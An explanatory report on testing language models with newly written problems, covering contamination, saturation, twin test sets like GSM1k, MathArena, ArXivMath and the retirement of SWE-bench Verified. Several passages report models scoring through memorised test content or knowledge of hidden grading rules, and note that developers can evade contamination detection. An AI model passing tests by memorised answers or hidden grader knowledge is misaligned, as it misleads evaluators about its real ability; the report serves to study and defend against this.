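# Testing language models on newly written problems: how to run a rolling test and what the scores show

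## What testing on new problems is meant to find out

A language model is an AI system trained on a very large body of text to continue the text a user gives it, which lets it answer questions, write programs and solve mathematics problems. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are sets of problems with known answers. Most benchmarks are public, and most models are trained on text from the public web, so a model may have been trained on the questions and their answers before anyone tests it. Testing on newly written problems is one way to avoid this problem.

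Suppose a model solves 90 of the 100 problems in a public mathematics test. It may be recalling the answers because its training data included those problems. It may have learned the standard methods from thousands of similar problems that its developer trained it on, without having seen any of the 100. Or it may be able to reason about problems unlike any in its training data. Testing the model on fresh problems, which were not available in the same or nearly the same form when the developer trained it, rules out recall. It does not distinguish between the other two explanations, because a model trained well on similar problems will also do well on fresh problems of a familiar type.

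In practice, scores reflect a mix of recall and problem solving. If a model recalls the answers to a share c of the problems and solves a share p of the rest, its score is c + (1 − c)p. A score of 90% could come from a model that recalls nothing and solves 90%, or from one that recalls half the answers and solves 80% of the rest. Testing the model on new problems of the same difficulty measures p alone, which is what most readers assumed the 90% meant.

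Real scores on new problems are usually hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 91.33% on ArXivMath, a test of research-level mathematics with checkable answers. The 49 problems came from abstracts of research papers posted in June 2026. But the model's knowledge also runs to June 2026, and Anthropic wrote that some overlap with the training data "cannot be ruled out". Even if the problems had clearly appeared after the model's knowledge ended, the score would not show how much the model's success depended on practice with similar problems.

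### How a model learns, and what a score is

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large amount of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model's training text contains more than 10 trillion tokens. The sources include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and synthetic data (examples written by other models). With this much text, a developer can filter out copies of known tests but cannot be sure of catching them all. Missed copies cause contamination, which is the presence of test problems, their answers or close copies in a model's training data.

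In an older experiment on contamination, researchers asked GPT-4 to fill in missing answer options from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of college-level knowledge. It produced the exact text 57% of the time, according to *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026). Knowing the subject is only limited help in guessing an option's exact words, so a good part of these matches presumably came from memory.

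After pretraining comes post-training, which turns the text predictor into a useful assistant and is where most drilling happens. In a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a piece of code that must pass certain tests. The model attempts a problem, the program marks the attempt right or wrong, and the training procedure makes attempts like the correct ones more likely. The model needs no worked solutions, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), an introduction to the method, presents as its main attraction. *DéjàQ* (2026) describes the method formally: the model receives a reward of 1 or 0 for each answer, less a penalty that grows as it drifts from a reference version of itself. Mathematics and programming suit the method because answers are easy to check, and for the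 same reason they supply many of the benchmarks. A developer can therefore drill a model on the type of problem in a test without using the test itself.

The training cutoff is the date after which, according to the developer, nothing was added to the training data. Testers rely heavily on it because a problem that first appeared later cannot have been in the data. But the date can be uncertain. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, while the company's training summary gives 6 August 2026 as the latest collection date for some of the data. A problem from June 2026 could therefore be in the training data even though it appeared after the stated cutoff, so a careful tester uses the later date.

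Accuracy is the share of problems in the test set that the model gets right. A model's output is partly random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. Testers therefore often average over several attempts, which estimates the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Anthropic's 91.33% is an average over four runs, equivalent to 179 right answers out of 196 problems. Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds can give a much higher score. A model with a one-in-four chance on every problem scores 25% by averaging but about 68% if one success in four attempts is enough, so a score is hard to judge unless the tester says which method they used.

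### When a test stops separating models

A test can also fail because models have become too good for it. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the ceiling and to each other that it no longer separates them. MMLU is a familiar example. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models have passed 90 on it and that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score, though a developer may also drop a test for reasons of cost or image. Tests used to take much longer to saturate. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation* contrasts MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that lasted more than 20 years, with the language tests GLUE and SQuAD 2.0, which lasted one or two.

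*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation using the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models. Dividing this gap by its standard error, roughly the size of difference that chance alone would produce, gives a ratio R. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. On a 400-problem test where the best model scores 92% and the fifth 90%, the index is 0.95. By this measure, nearly half of the 60 benchmarks examined in the paper are saturated.

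That share depends on a judgment call by Akhtar and colleagues. They treat a test of n problems as if it had only √n, so that very large tests don't dominate. Counting all 400 problems would lower the index in the example from 0.95 to 0.38. They found that the choice barely changes how benchmarks rank by saturation, but it changes the category most of them fall into. They also distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models score close together but well below the ceiling. A stagnant test may become useful again when a better kind of model arrives.

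A rolling test set is one whose maintainers replace or add problems on a schedule, so that each generation of models is tested on some new ones. This helps against contamination, though *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) warns that a recent publication date alone does not make a test set clean. It helps against saturation only if the new problems are also harder. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on newly held mathematics contests, and the best one, GPT-5, still averaged 91.3% across four of them. They expected such contests to saturate as early as 2026.

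### What can be new about a problem

Suppose the training data contained this problem: "A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each. How many rolls are there?" A tester could write new problems that differ from it a little or a lot.

| What changes | Invented example | Explanations a right answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | "Eight rolls fit on a tray, and a baker fills a dozen trays. How many rolls is that?" (96) | Recall, drilling, reasoning |
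| The problem, within a known type | "A printer binds 15 booklets an hour for 6 hours and throws out 4 faulty ones. How many are left?" (86) | Drilling, reasoning |
| The kind of problem | "Work from right to left, and at each plus sign double the running total before adding the next number. What is 2 + 3 + 4?" (24) | Reasoning |

The reworded baker problem is not fresh. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts rewording as contamination but acknowledges that this is disputed, because it is hard to tell whether a model that solves the reworded version remembers the original or works the answer out. Balunovic and colleagues make a related objection to tests that alter existing problems, because the altered problem still calls for the same reasoning.

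The booklet problem is new but of a known type. So are the grade-school problems that Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned to match an older set for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Most rolling tests consist of problems like this. A model tested on questions from a new contest, for example, may have practised on decades of similar ones.

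The plus-sign puzzle is meant to be a new kind of problem, one whose rules, format or required method differ from what the model was trained on. Whether it is new depends on the model, because puzzles with invented arithmetic rules are fairly common in school competitions, and this one will be routine for a model trained on them. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, argue that evaluators should care most about performance on tasks that are truly new to the model. They picture a small ring around every training example, with no test problem allowed inside any ring. They leave open how to measure similarity and how wide the rings should be, and a tester who cannot see the training data has no direct way to draw them.

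How much practice on similar problems matters depends on what the score is for. A business that wants invoices added up has no reason to mind that the model practised on invoices, but a laboratory that wants help with a question nobody has asked before has good reason to mind if the score came from such practice. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) show in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that this practice distorts comparisons between models, though they do not regard it as cheating. A worse model "may have simply crammed better for the test", according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. The essay's remedy is to give every model the same practice material before testing, which works only if the tester can train the models further.

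Drilling a model on one subject can also build broader skill. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports an experiment in which training on mathematics problems, with almost no programming among them, raised a model's score on the programming test HumanEval from 58.5% to 82.9%. But this is weak evidence about how such training carries over to new kinds of problems, because HumanEval has been public since 2021 and its short programming tasks are a familiar kind.

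### From the held-out test to the rolling one

Scoring a model on material it has not seen is standard practice in machine learning, and benchmarks built on it go back to the late 1950s. A researcher splits the data, fits the model on the training set and scores it on the held-out test set. As Sculley and colleagues explain, the score predicts performance on future data because both sets are independent draws from the same source. Reusing the test set weakens this reasoning. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) points out that once a team changes its model in response to a test score, the model depends on the test data, and the score can keep rising while true performance stays the same. If a hundred versions of a model each had a true accuracy of 80% and made their mistakes independently, the highest score among them on a 100-problem test would be about 90%.

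Reusing a test did less harm than theory had led people to fear, partly because real versions of a model share many of their mistakes. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in over one hundred competitions on the Kaggle platform and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, that is, of models fitted to the particular test. Training on the web caused a bigger problem, because model builders had long put their test sets online and the training data could include those tests. From about 2023, test builders began to rely on dates to avoid material that models could have trained on. The survey by Chen and colleagues lists LatestEval from 2023, then LiveBench and LiveCodeBench from 2024. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) gathered programming problems dated from May 2023 onward and compared models on those published after the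 models' training cutoffs.

Anyone planning a test on new problems first has to decide whether they are worth obtaining, since an old test may already answer the question. If they are, the tester needs a source of problems and a way to check that they are new, and then has to decide how many problems and attempts the comparison requires. Models from different years will have been tested on different problems, so the tester has to put their scores on a common scale to measure progress. The tester can then ask whether the problems were of a new kind or only new examples of a familiar kind, and how strong a conclusion the scores support.

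## Deciding whether new problems are worth the cost

An old test is worth replacing if its scores would lead someone to a wrong decision. Exposure to the problems can make a model look more capable than it is, which matters to a hospital deciding whether the model is accurate enough to use at all. It can also put models in the wrong order if the test appeared more in some models' training data than in others'. That is the main concern for a buyer choosing between two models.

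The most direct way to find out how misleading a test has become is to write a new test that matches it in content and difficulty. If the match is good, the difference between a model's scores on the two tests shows how much the old test inflates its score.

### The rebuilt image tests

The best-known early twin test sets come from image recognition. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs, and by 2019 researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same test pictures for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt both test sets by drawing new pictures from the original sources and following the original labelling instructions. The new test sets contained 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

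Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model fell from 83% to 72%. The order of the models hardly changed. The newest models tended to lose the least. If ten years of tuning had fitted the models to the old images, the newest should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them. On CIFAR-10 the new score was roughly 1.69 times the old score minus 72.7, so a model with 90% on the old test got about 79% on the new one, while a model with 98% got about 93%.

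Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder than the original ImageNet images. Chance could explain only about a point of difference in either direction, and they could recover the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images. If they are right, the harder images lowered scores by around ten points, even though the team had copied the original procedure step by step. A lower score on a new version of a test is evidence that the old scores were inflated only if the tester can show that the new version is no harder.

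### GSM1k, a twin for a language-model test

GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Zhang and colleagues built a matching set, GSM1k, with human writers hired by the company Scale AI. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a set number of steps to solve, without help from any language model. Reviewers checked the 2,108 drafts, and then other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. The team discarded problems where the two answers differed, which left 1,419, and a quality audit reduced these to 1,375. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than the old ones, which can make them harder for a model, so the team dropped another 170 to make the two sets more alike and kept 1,205.

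They then checked the match in several ways. Annotators who had not written any of the problems tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem from a group that also had four GSM8K problems. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, and the difference from the 20% expected by guessing could easily be due to chance. In a timed test, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. Two older models, whose training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

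The timed test and the old models are weaker evidence than they seem that GSM1k and GSM8K are equally difficult. With 14 people and the spread Zhang and colleagues report, the timed result is compatible with GSM1k being anything from about a tenth harder to a quarter easier. The old models solved too few problems for a gap to appear. The largest version of GPT-2 scored 0.9% on GSM8K and 0.7% on GSM1k. The main results are better evidence, because nearly every model should have scored lower on GSM1k if it were clearly harder, and several strong models scored slightly higher.

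| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Gap (points) | Gap with a different prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

The largest drop was 8 points. Scores dropped at almost every model size in some families, notably Phi and Mistral, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. The last column shows how much one model's gap can depend on the prompt. DeepSeek-Math 7B RL scored 3 points higher on GSM1k than on GSM8k with the standard prompt and 6 points lower with the alternative, so the pattern across families is more reliable than any one model's gap.

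A strong model can show only a small gap even if it was trained on the old problems, because recall adds points only on problems it would otherwise have missed. Yi-6B-Chat fails 64% of the new problems, so its gap of 8 points corresponds to recalling about 12% of GSM8K. GPT-4o solves 93% of the new problems, so even if it had recalled a quarter of the old ones, its gap would be under 2 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance on a test of this size. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the view that strong models had learned elementary reasoning well enough for exposure not to matter. Anyone who only wants to know how well GPT-4o does grade-school arithmetic could rely on the old score, whether or not the model had been trained on those problems.

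To test whether the weaker models' gaps came from memory, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, assuming that a model assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps. The paper reports the strength of this relationship as 0.36, but calls that figure a rank correlation in one place and a squared correlation in others. Probability would account for about 13% of the variation in the ranking of gaps if 0.36 is the correlation, and 36% if it is the square, so most of the variation has some other source either way. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps although it assigned the text a fairly low probability, while the Llemma models had small gaps although they assigned it a fairly high one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on data resembling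 the test, or chose among versions of a model by their GSM8K scores.

*Excess Separability* (2026) adds that the gaps could also come from imperfect matching, from a kind of difficulty that nobody matched, or from models having adapted to the surface conventions of GSM8K. It proposes checking the twin independently by testing whether a classifier can tell the two sets apart by incidental features of the text. The known checks make a large difference in difficulty unlikely, but a gap of two or three points in a single model could easily come from imperfect matching.

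### Whether the pattern still holds

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports a comparison close to a twin test for current models, though it uses altered tasks instead of newly written ones. It tested two coding agents (models that work through a task with software tools) on 89 tasks from a test called DeepSWE, then on MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of the same tasks and updates the grading to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%.

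These drops are about twice as large as the worst in GSM1k, and they occur in strong models, so the reassuring finding of 2024 may no longer hold. But nobody showed that the altered tasks are as easy as the originals. The comparison also includes no model known not to have seen the original tasks, and with 89 tasks, chance could shift each score by several points. Kimi still scored higher than DeepSeek on the altered tasks, though its lead narrowed from 8 points to 5.5.

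More specific signs of exposure came from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. One task is to write a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale, with no vocal ranges specified. When the testers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges that the hidden grading program checks. An automatic judge found apparent knowledge of hidden rules in Kimi-K3.1-Pro's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

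### If only the order matters

People mostly use test scores to compare models, and if every model gains about equally from exposure, an inflated test still ranks them correctly. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared how 47 public models ranked on the original questions from four well-known tests and on paraphrased versions. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. To check that the method could detect a problem, they also looked at models that researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. One of these ranked 17 places lower on the paraphrased GSM8K questions than on the originals.

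Paraphrases are a weak substitute for fresh problems, because a model that memorised the original may still recognise the new wording. Xiao and Cheng therefore repeated the comparison with newly generated equivalents, and the correlation was 0.972. Even this high correlation means that a typical model among the 47 moved by about three places. Some of this movement comes from using a different set of questions, but a shift of three places could change the decision of a buyer choosing between the first and fourth models on a list.

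The 47 models are also old, from families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and models from different developers seem to have had similar exposure to the tests. That may change. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two copies of a model, one trained on 15,000 clean examples and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six entire tests. The copy trained on the tests averaged 53.3% on them, and the other averaged 42.5%. If one developer trained on the tests and another didn't, a gap of that size would change the order of most models that are hard to choose between.

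### Why not remove the leaked problems?

It would be cheaper to find the problems that have leaked and keep the rest of the old test. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) looked for test questions in DCLM-baseline, a large public collection of web text for training models, and flagged 27.7% of MMLU and 16.2% of its harder successor MMLU-Pro as contaminated. But most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't search the text a particular model was trained on.

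The outsider can instead look for traces of leaked test problems in the model itself. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four base models (models that have had pretraining but no post-training) a few solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing past the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same tests, with their correct answers. It reproduced 80% of GSM8K this way, and 96% of the programming test HumanEval. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked problems, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and the model dropped from first of the four to last.

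This is strong evidence of exposure, but the adjusted score is a poor estimate of skill because it assumes the model would have failed every leaked problem. Based on the published figures, ERNIE got about 92% of the leaked GSM8K problems right and about 86% of the others. If the others were new to it, exposure added about 5 points to its overall score of 91%, but the adjustment subtracts 74. The others may not have been new, though, since a model can learn from a problem without reciting it. The true inflation could be almost anywhere between 5 and 74 points, and only testing the model on new problems would show how large it is.

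According to Xiao and Cheng, a developer who wants to hide exposure can also evade all the existing detection methods, and later reinforcement learning can conceal the traces. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of translation and grammar, points out that detecting contamination afterwards doesn't undo it. Detection is still a good way to decide when a test needs replacing, because it costs much less than writing a new test and a clear positive result is hard to explain away.

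### Saturation

A test can become saturated even if none of its problems leak. Akhtar and colleagues classed 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied as saturated (a saturation index of at least 0.7) and looked for properties that predict saturation. The best predictors were a test's age and its number of problems. Whether the problems were public or private made no detectable difference.

Only 4 of the 60 tests were private, which is too few to conclude that keeping problems secret is pointless. Suppose privacy halved the rate of saturation, from 48% to 24%. Two or more of the four private tests would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, so a study of this size could easily miss the effect. Secrecy could also keep models from recalling answers without preventing saturation, since a model that gets better at the skill will reach the ceiling of a secret test too.

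The other two findings are also less firm than they sound. The formula for the index includes the number of problems, so a larger test gets a lower index for the same spread of scores. 43% of tests under two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old. The paper reports that this difference is not statistically significant, although age did matter in an analysis that took other properties into account.

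Akhtar and colleagues still recommend refreshing tests regularly, such as by rotating hidden subsets of problems, but their data show that this isn't enough. LiveBench, a rolling test, had trouble separating the best models despite its new problems. Its index is 0.99, and its top five models are within 1.1 points of each other at about 79%. LiveCodeBench, which also adds new problems, gets 0.77, but that figure depends on Akhtar and colleagues treating a test of 1,000 problems as if it had about 32. If all 1,000 count, its index falls almost to zero, while LiveBench's is still about 0.70.

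New problems spread models' scores apart again only if they are hard in a way current models haven't mastered, and such problems have become difficult to write. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual recipe as text-only tasks that an expert can solve within several hours and that have easily graded answers, and calls this recipe obsolete. The essay suggests using images, much longer tasks, answers that need human judgment, or problems that no human has solved, and acknowledges that all of these take more time and money. A tester planning to write 500 more questions in the old style should therefore try a handful on the best current model first.

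### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports in public Python projects. A model receives the bug report and the code and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI published the set in 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each task, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the set.

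One problem was faulty grading. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. Its engineers examined the 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a particular implementation. In one task the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tests checked for features that weren't in the report. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose tasks on which a model had struggled. But about 82 tasks were flawed, which is 16% of the 500. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score about 84%, only about 3 points above the best score at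 the time.

The other reason was that models had already been exposed to the problems. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized material. All three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or the exact wording of some task descriptions. OpenAI didn't estimate how many points this exposure had added to any model's score.

The two problems make each other worse. If a test accepts only one function name, a model that has memorized the original fix can pass where a better programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible as written. On one of them, its reasoning referred to a parameter that the tests required but the task description did not, information that apparently came from the project's release notes. At the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect more memorization as easily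 as better programming.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit suggested that about 30% of the new test's tasks were broken. An automated review with a final human check found faults in 27.4% of the 731 public tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found faults in 34.1%. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 of those 80.3 percentage points came from broken tasks. Some of these have tests so loose that an incomplete fix passes.

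### What a new test costs

The most serious risk of replacing a test is that the new one has errors nobody has found yet, as the SWE-Bench Pro case shows. Users have had years to find the mistakes in an old test, but a new one comes with no list of known faults. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still reports results for that retired test, under the label "Flawed", using the 484 tasks that work on Epoch's system. Errors lower the highest possible score and shrink the differences between models. If 30% of a test's problems are impossible to pass, models that would have scored 90% and 80% will score 63% and 56%. Independent solving catches many mistakes before release. About a third of the GSM1k drafts had been dropped by the end of that stage, though some were probably sound problems that a solver got wrong. Models can now help find mistakes too, as they did in OpenAI's audit.

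GSM1k cost about $180,000 in payments to annotators, including the checks, or about $149 for each problem kept. Annotators earned $20 to $25 an hour, so each usable problem in grade-school arithmetic took six to seven and a half hours of work. Harder tests cost far more. In a podcast by Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks, the host spoke of millions of dollars for new tests at the frontier, many of which saturate within months. Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks there, guessed that AI tools had roughly doubled the speed of the work, but he also described building programming tasks that models had mastered before the test was released.

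Greg Burnham, who leads the group's benchmarking, gave two replies in the same discussion. The first was that high-effort tests can last. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, took about two years to saturate, and its makers had paid experts to check one another's questions. The second was that a test already saturated on the day of its release still provides information, because it shows that models can do something its builders expected to be hard. This is true, but building a test is an expensive way to learn it. Burnham gives better practical advice, which is to try a sample task on a current model before building anything, and to release small sets quickly instead of polishing a large one for months.

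Small sets give imprecise scores. A model that scores 80% on 50 problems could easily have a true accuracy of 70% or 90%. A tester who can afford only 50 new problems may learn less from them than from 1,000 old ones, even if scores on the old ones are inflated by a few points.

New problems also make results harder to reproduce, because the tester usually has to keep them secret. *M-GATE* keeps its test set private, publishes only sample questions, and acknowledges that this limits what outsiders can check. Zhang and colleagues found a reasonable compromise for GSM1k, withholding the problems but committing in advance to publish them by June 2025, or earlier if three open models built on different base models reached 95%. Others could check the problems once secrecy no longer mattered much. In the meantime, testing commercial models meant sending the questions to their developers' servers,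 so the team also kept a few problems unused in case the rest leaked.

Finally, a score of 70% on this year's problems can't be compared directly with 70% on last year's, so once a test is replaced, yearly scores no longer show progress unless the tester links the two tests. The easiest way to link them is to run both on the same models before dropping the old one.

### When to renew, keep or run both

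The old test is enough if exposure couldn't change the decision. Exposure generally pushes scores up, so if a job requires 70% accuracy and a model gets 55% on a public test with a sound answer key, it can be rejected without paying for new problems. A wide lead over another model is also fairly safe. Among the older models that Xiao and Cheng studied, uneven exposure accounted for no more than 3.5 points in 95% of cases, which usually wouldn't erase a 12-point lead but could erase a 2-point one. These margins hold only if no developer trained heavily on the test, so they don't apply to a model that can recite it.

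A test is worth renewing if a decision depends on a high score being accurate, if there are clear signs that some models had much more exposure to its problems than others, or if the answer key is so faulty that the best models are close to the highest score an honest solver could get. SWE-bench Verified met the last condition and probably the first two. If the test is saturated, renewing it makes sense only if the new problems are harder. Sometimes it is better to retire the test without replacing it. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a test is a valid measure of some skill and the best models have reached its ceiling, they may have mastered the skill.

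In less clear cases, a small set of new problems written to match the old test can show whether a full replacement is needed. At GSM1k's price, 300 new problems would cost about $45,000. Comparing scores on them with scores on an old test of 1,000 problems would detect inflation of about 5 points in a model that scores around 80%, but not inflation of 2 points. If none of the models that matter shows a gap, the old test can stay in use for another year.

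Both tests are worth running if people rely on the old one to follow progress over time. The old scores continue the trend, the new scores help show how far to trust it, and models tested on both link the two. These models should include some older and weaker ones as well as the newest. If only the newest models score lower on the new test, that suggests they were exposed to the old problems in training, whereas a drop across all models suggests that the new test is harder.

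## Finding or writing problems no model has seen

Writing a new, hard problem with a correct answer takes skilled work, and the sources of problems differ mainly in who does that work. Contest committees and researchers do most of it at no charge to the tester, but they choose problems for their own purposes. A tester who commissions problems can decide what they cover but has to pay for all the work. Programs can generate any number of problems, though these are usually easy or repetitive.

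### Contests for people

Mathematics contests come closest to a ready-made supply of unseen problems. Their organisers write new problems every year and check that nothing similar has appeared before. Balunovic and colleagues built MathArena on these contests, and their procedure is a good guide for anyone using problems written for people to test models.

MathArena's researchers pick a contest that is hard for current models, copy the problems from the official source into a common format and check each one by hand for typing errors. Soon after the contest, they give every problem to every model four times, asking for the final answer in a marked box. A program called a parser turns the boxed text into a mathematical expression and checks whether it equals the official answer, so a model that writes 2/4 instead of 1/2 still gets credit. A language model separately judges whether the two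 answers match, and a person reviews every case where it disagrees with the parser. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a later paper on MathArena, reports that they disagree on under 1% of answers. The extra checks matter because contests have few problems. In a 30-problem contest, misreading a model's correct answer to one problem on all four attempts lowers its score by 3.3 percentage points.

Proofs take more work to mark. Contests rarely publish their marking schemes, so MathArena's graders write their own. Two graders then mark each anonymous solution independently. For the 2025 Putnam, a contest for American undergraduates, the organisers agreed to mark the models' proofs themselves.

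The first version of MathArena had 162 problems from seven contests. Running more than 50 models on them cost about $2,000 in fees, not counting development. Most of these contests fall between February and July, so the supply of new problems is uneven over the year. The steadiest source is Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, which gives MathArena one new problem a week. Its answers aren't public, so the team checks the models' answers by submitting them to the site.

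Contest problems favour models good at short, self-contained puzzles that need little specialist knowledge. They can also become too easy for models within a year or so. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Project Euler was the only original set the team still maintained. The team had added the 2026 editions of two high-school contests, but these were useful mainly for testing smaller models.

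The team also searched the 2025 contests for problems that four leading models had failed on all four attempts. At a late stage it had 24, but closer checking showed that half were flawed. Choosing problems because models fail them tends to select faulty problems. If 1 contest problem in 100 is faulty and models can solve 98 of the other 99, half of the problems they fail will be faulty. This selection also makes later progress look larger than it is. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in five has a 41% chance of failing four times in a row, so the same four models would probably score above zero if the team ran them again.

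### New research papers

Research papers offer harder and more plentiful material. Mathematicians post thousands of papers a month on arXiv, a website for papers that have not yet been through peer review. MathArena's team uses some of them to build ArXivMath, the test that Anthropic used for Claude Mythos 5.1.

Each month, Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reads abstracts from the previous month and drafts a question from each abstract that states a result with a single definite answer, such as a number or a formula. This produces about 200 drafts. The model then discards questions that make no sense without the paper, adds conditions that appear only in the full text, and removes questions whose answer could be inferred from earlier work. It also drops papers that mention using AI in the research and checks online that the authors have published in the field before. A member of the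 team reviews the remaining questions and removes any doubtful ones, which leaves about 30.

An invented example, much easier than real research, shows why these checks matter. Suppose an abstract reads: "We study n seats with at least two empty seats between any two occupied ones. We prove that at most n/3 seats, rounded down, can be occupied, confirming an earlier conjecture." The drafting model picks n = 100 and writes: "There are 100 seats, and at least two empty seats must lie between any two occupied ones. How many people can sit down?" The formula gives 33, a whole number that a parser can easily grade.

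But 33 is wrong for the question as written. If the seats are in a row, people can take seats 1, 4, 7 and so on up to 100, which makes 34. The paper is about a round table, where seat 100 is next to seat 1, but only the full text mentions the table. A model that correctly answers 34 for a row would be marked wrong. Adding "around a round table" to the question fixes it. If nobody notices the mistake, several strong models agreeing on 34 may prompt a reviewer to look again. MathArena's reviewers recheck the questions after the models have answered them.

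The repaired question can still fail in a second way. The abstract says that the result confirms an earlier conjecture, so a model that saw the conjecture in training can answer 33 without working anything out, even though the question appeared after the training cutoff. Rewording can't fix this, so the question has to be dropped.

ArXivMath favours areas of mathematics whose results fit into a short answer and leaves out most of what mathematicians prove. It also relies heavily on one model, Gemini, to draft and filter the questions, and Gemini is then tested on them. This could help or hurt Gemini's score, and drafting some of the questions with a different model would show by how much. The team turns off web search during the test because the source papers are online, although mathematicians who use these models would normally leave it on.

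The same process can produce other kinds of problem. For BrokenArXiv, the drafting model changes a true statement into a false one, and the test checks whether a model claims to prove the false version. About 50 of these problems make it through the process each month. For ArXivLean, models must write proofs that a computer can check. GPT-5.4 cost nearly $10 per answer on the first edition, so the team updates this test every three months.

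In *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, Liang, Yu and colleagues present ArxivRollBench, a test that turns passages from new papers in eight fields into multiple-choice questions. The model has to put shuffled sentences back in order, fit missing sentences into gaps, or choose the text that comes next. The original passage supplies the answer, so nobody has to write or check anything. The team plans a new edition every six months and publishes each one after use. The reported error margins imply that a single edition has more than 10,000 sentence-ordering questions.

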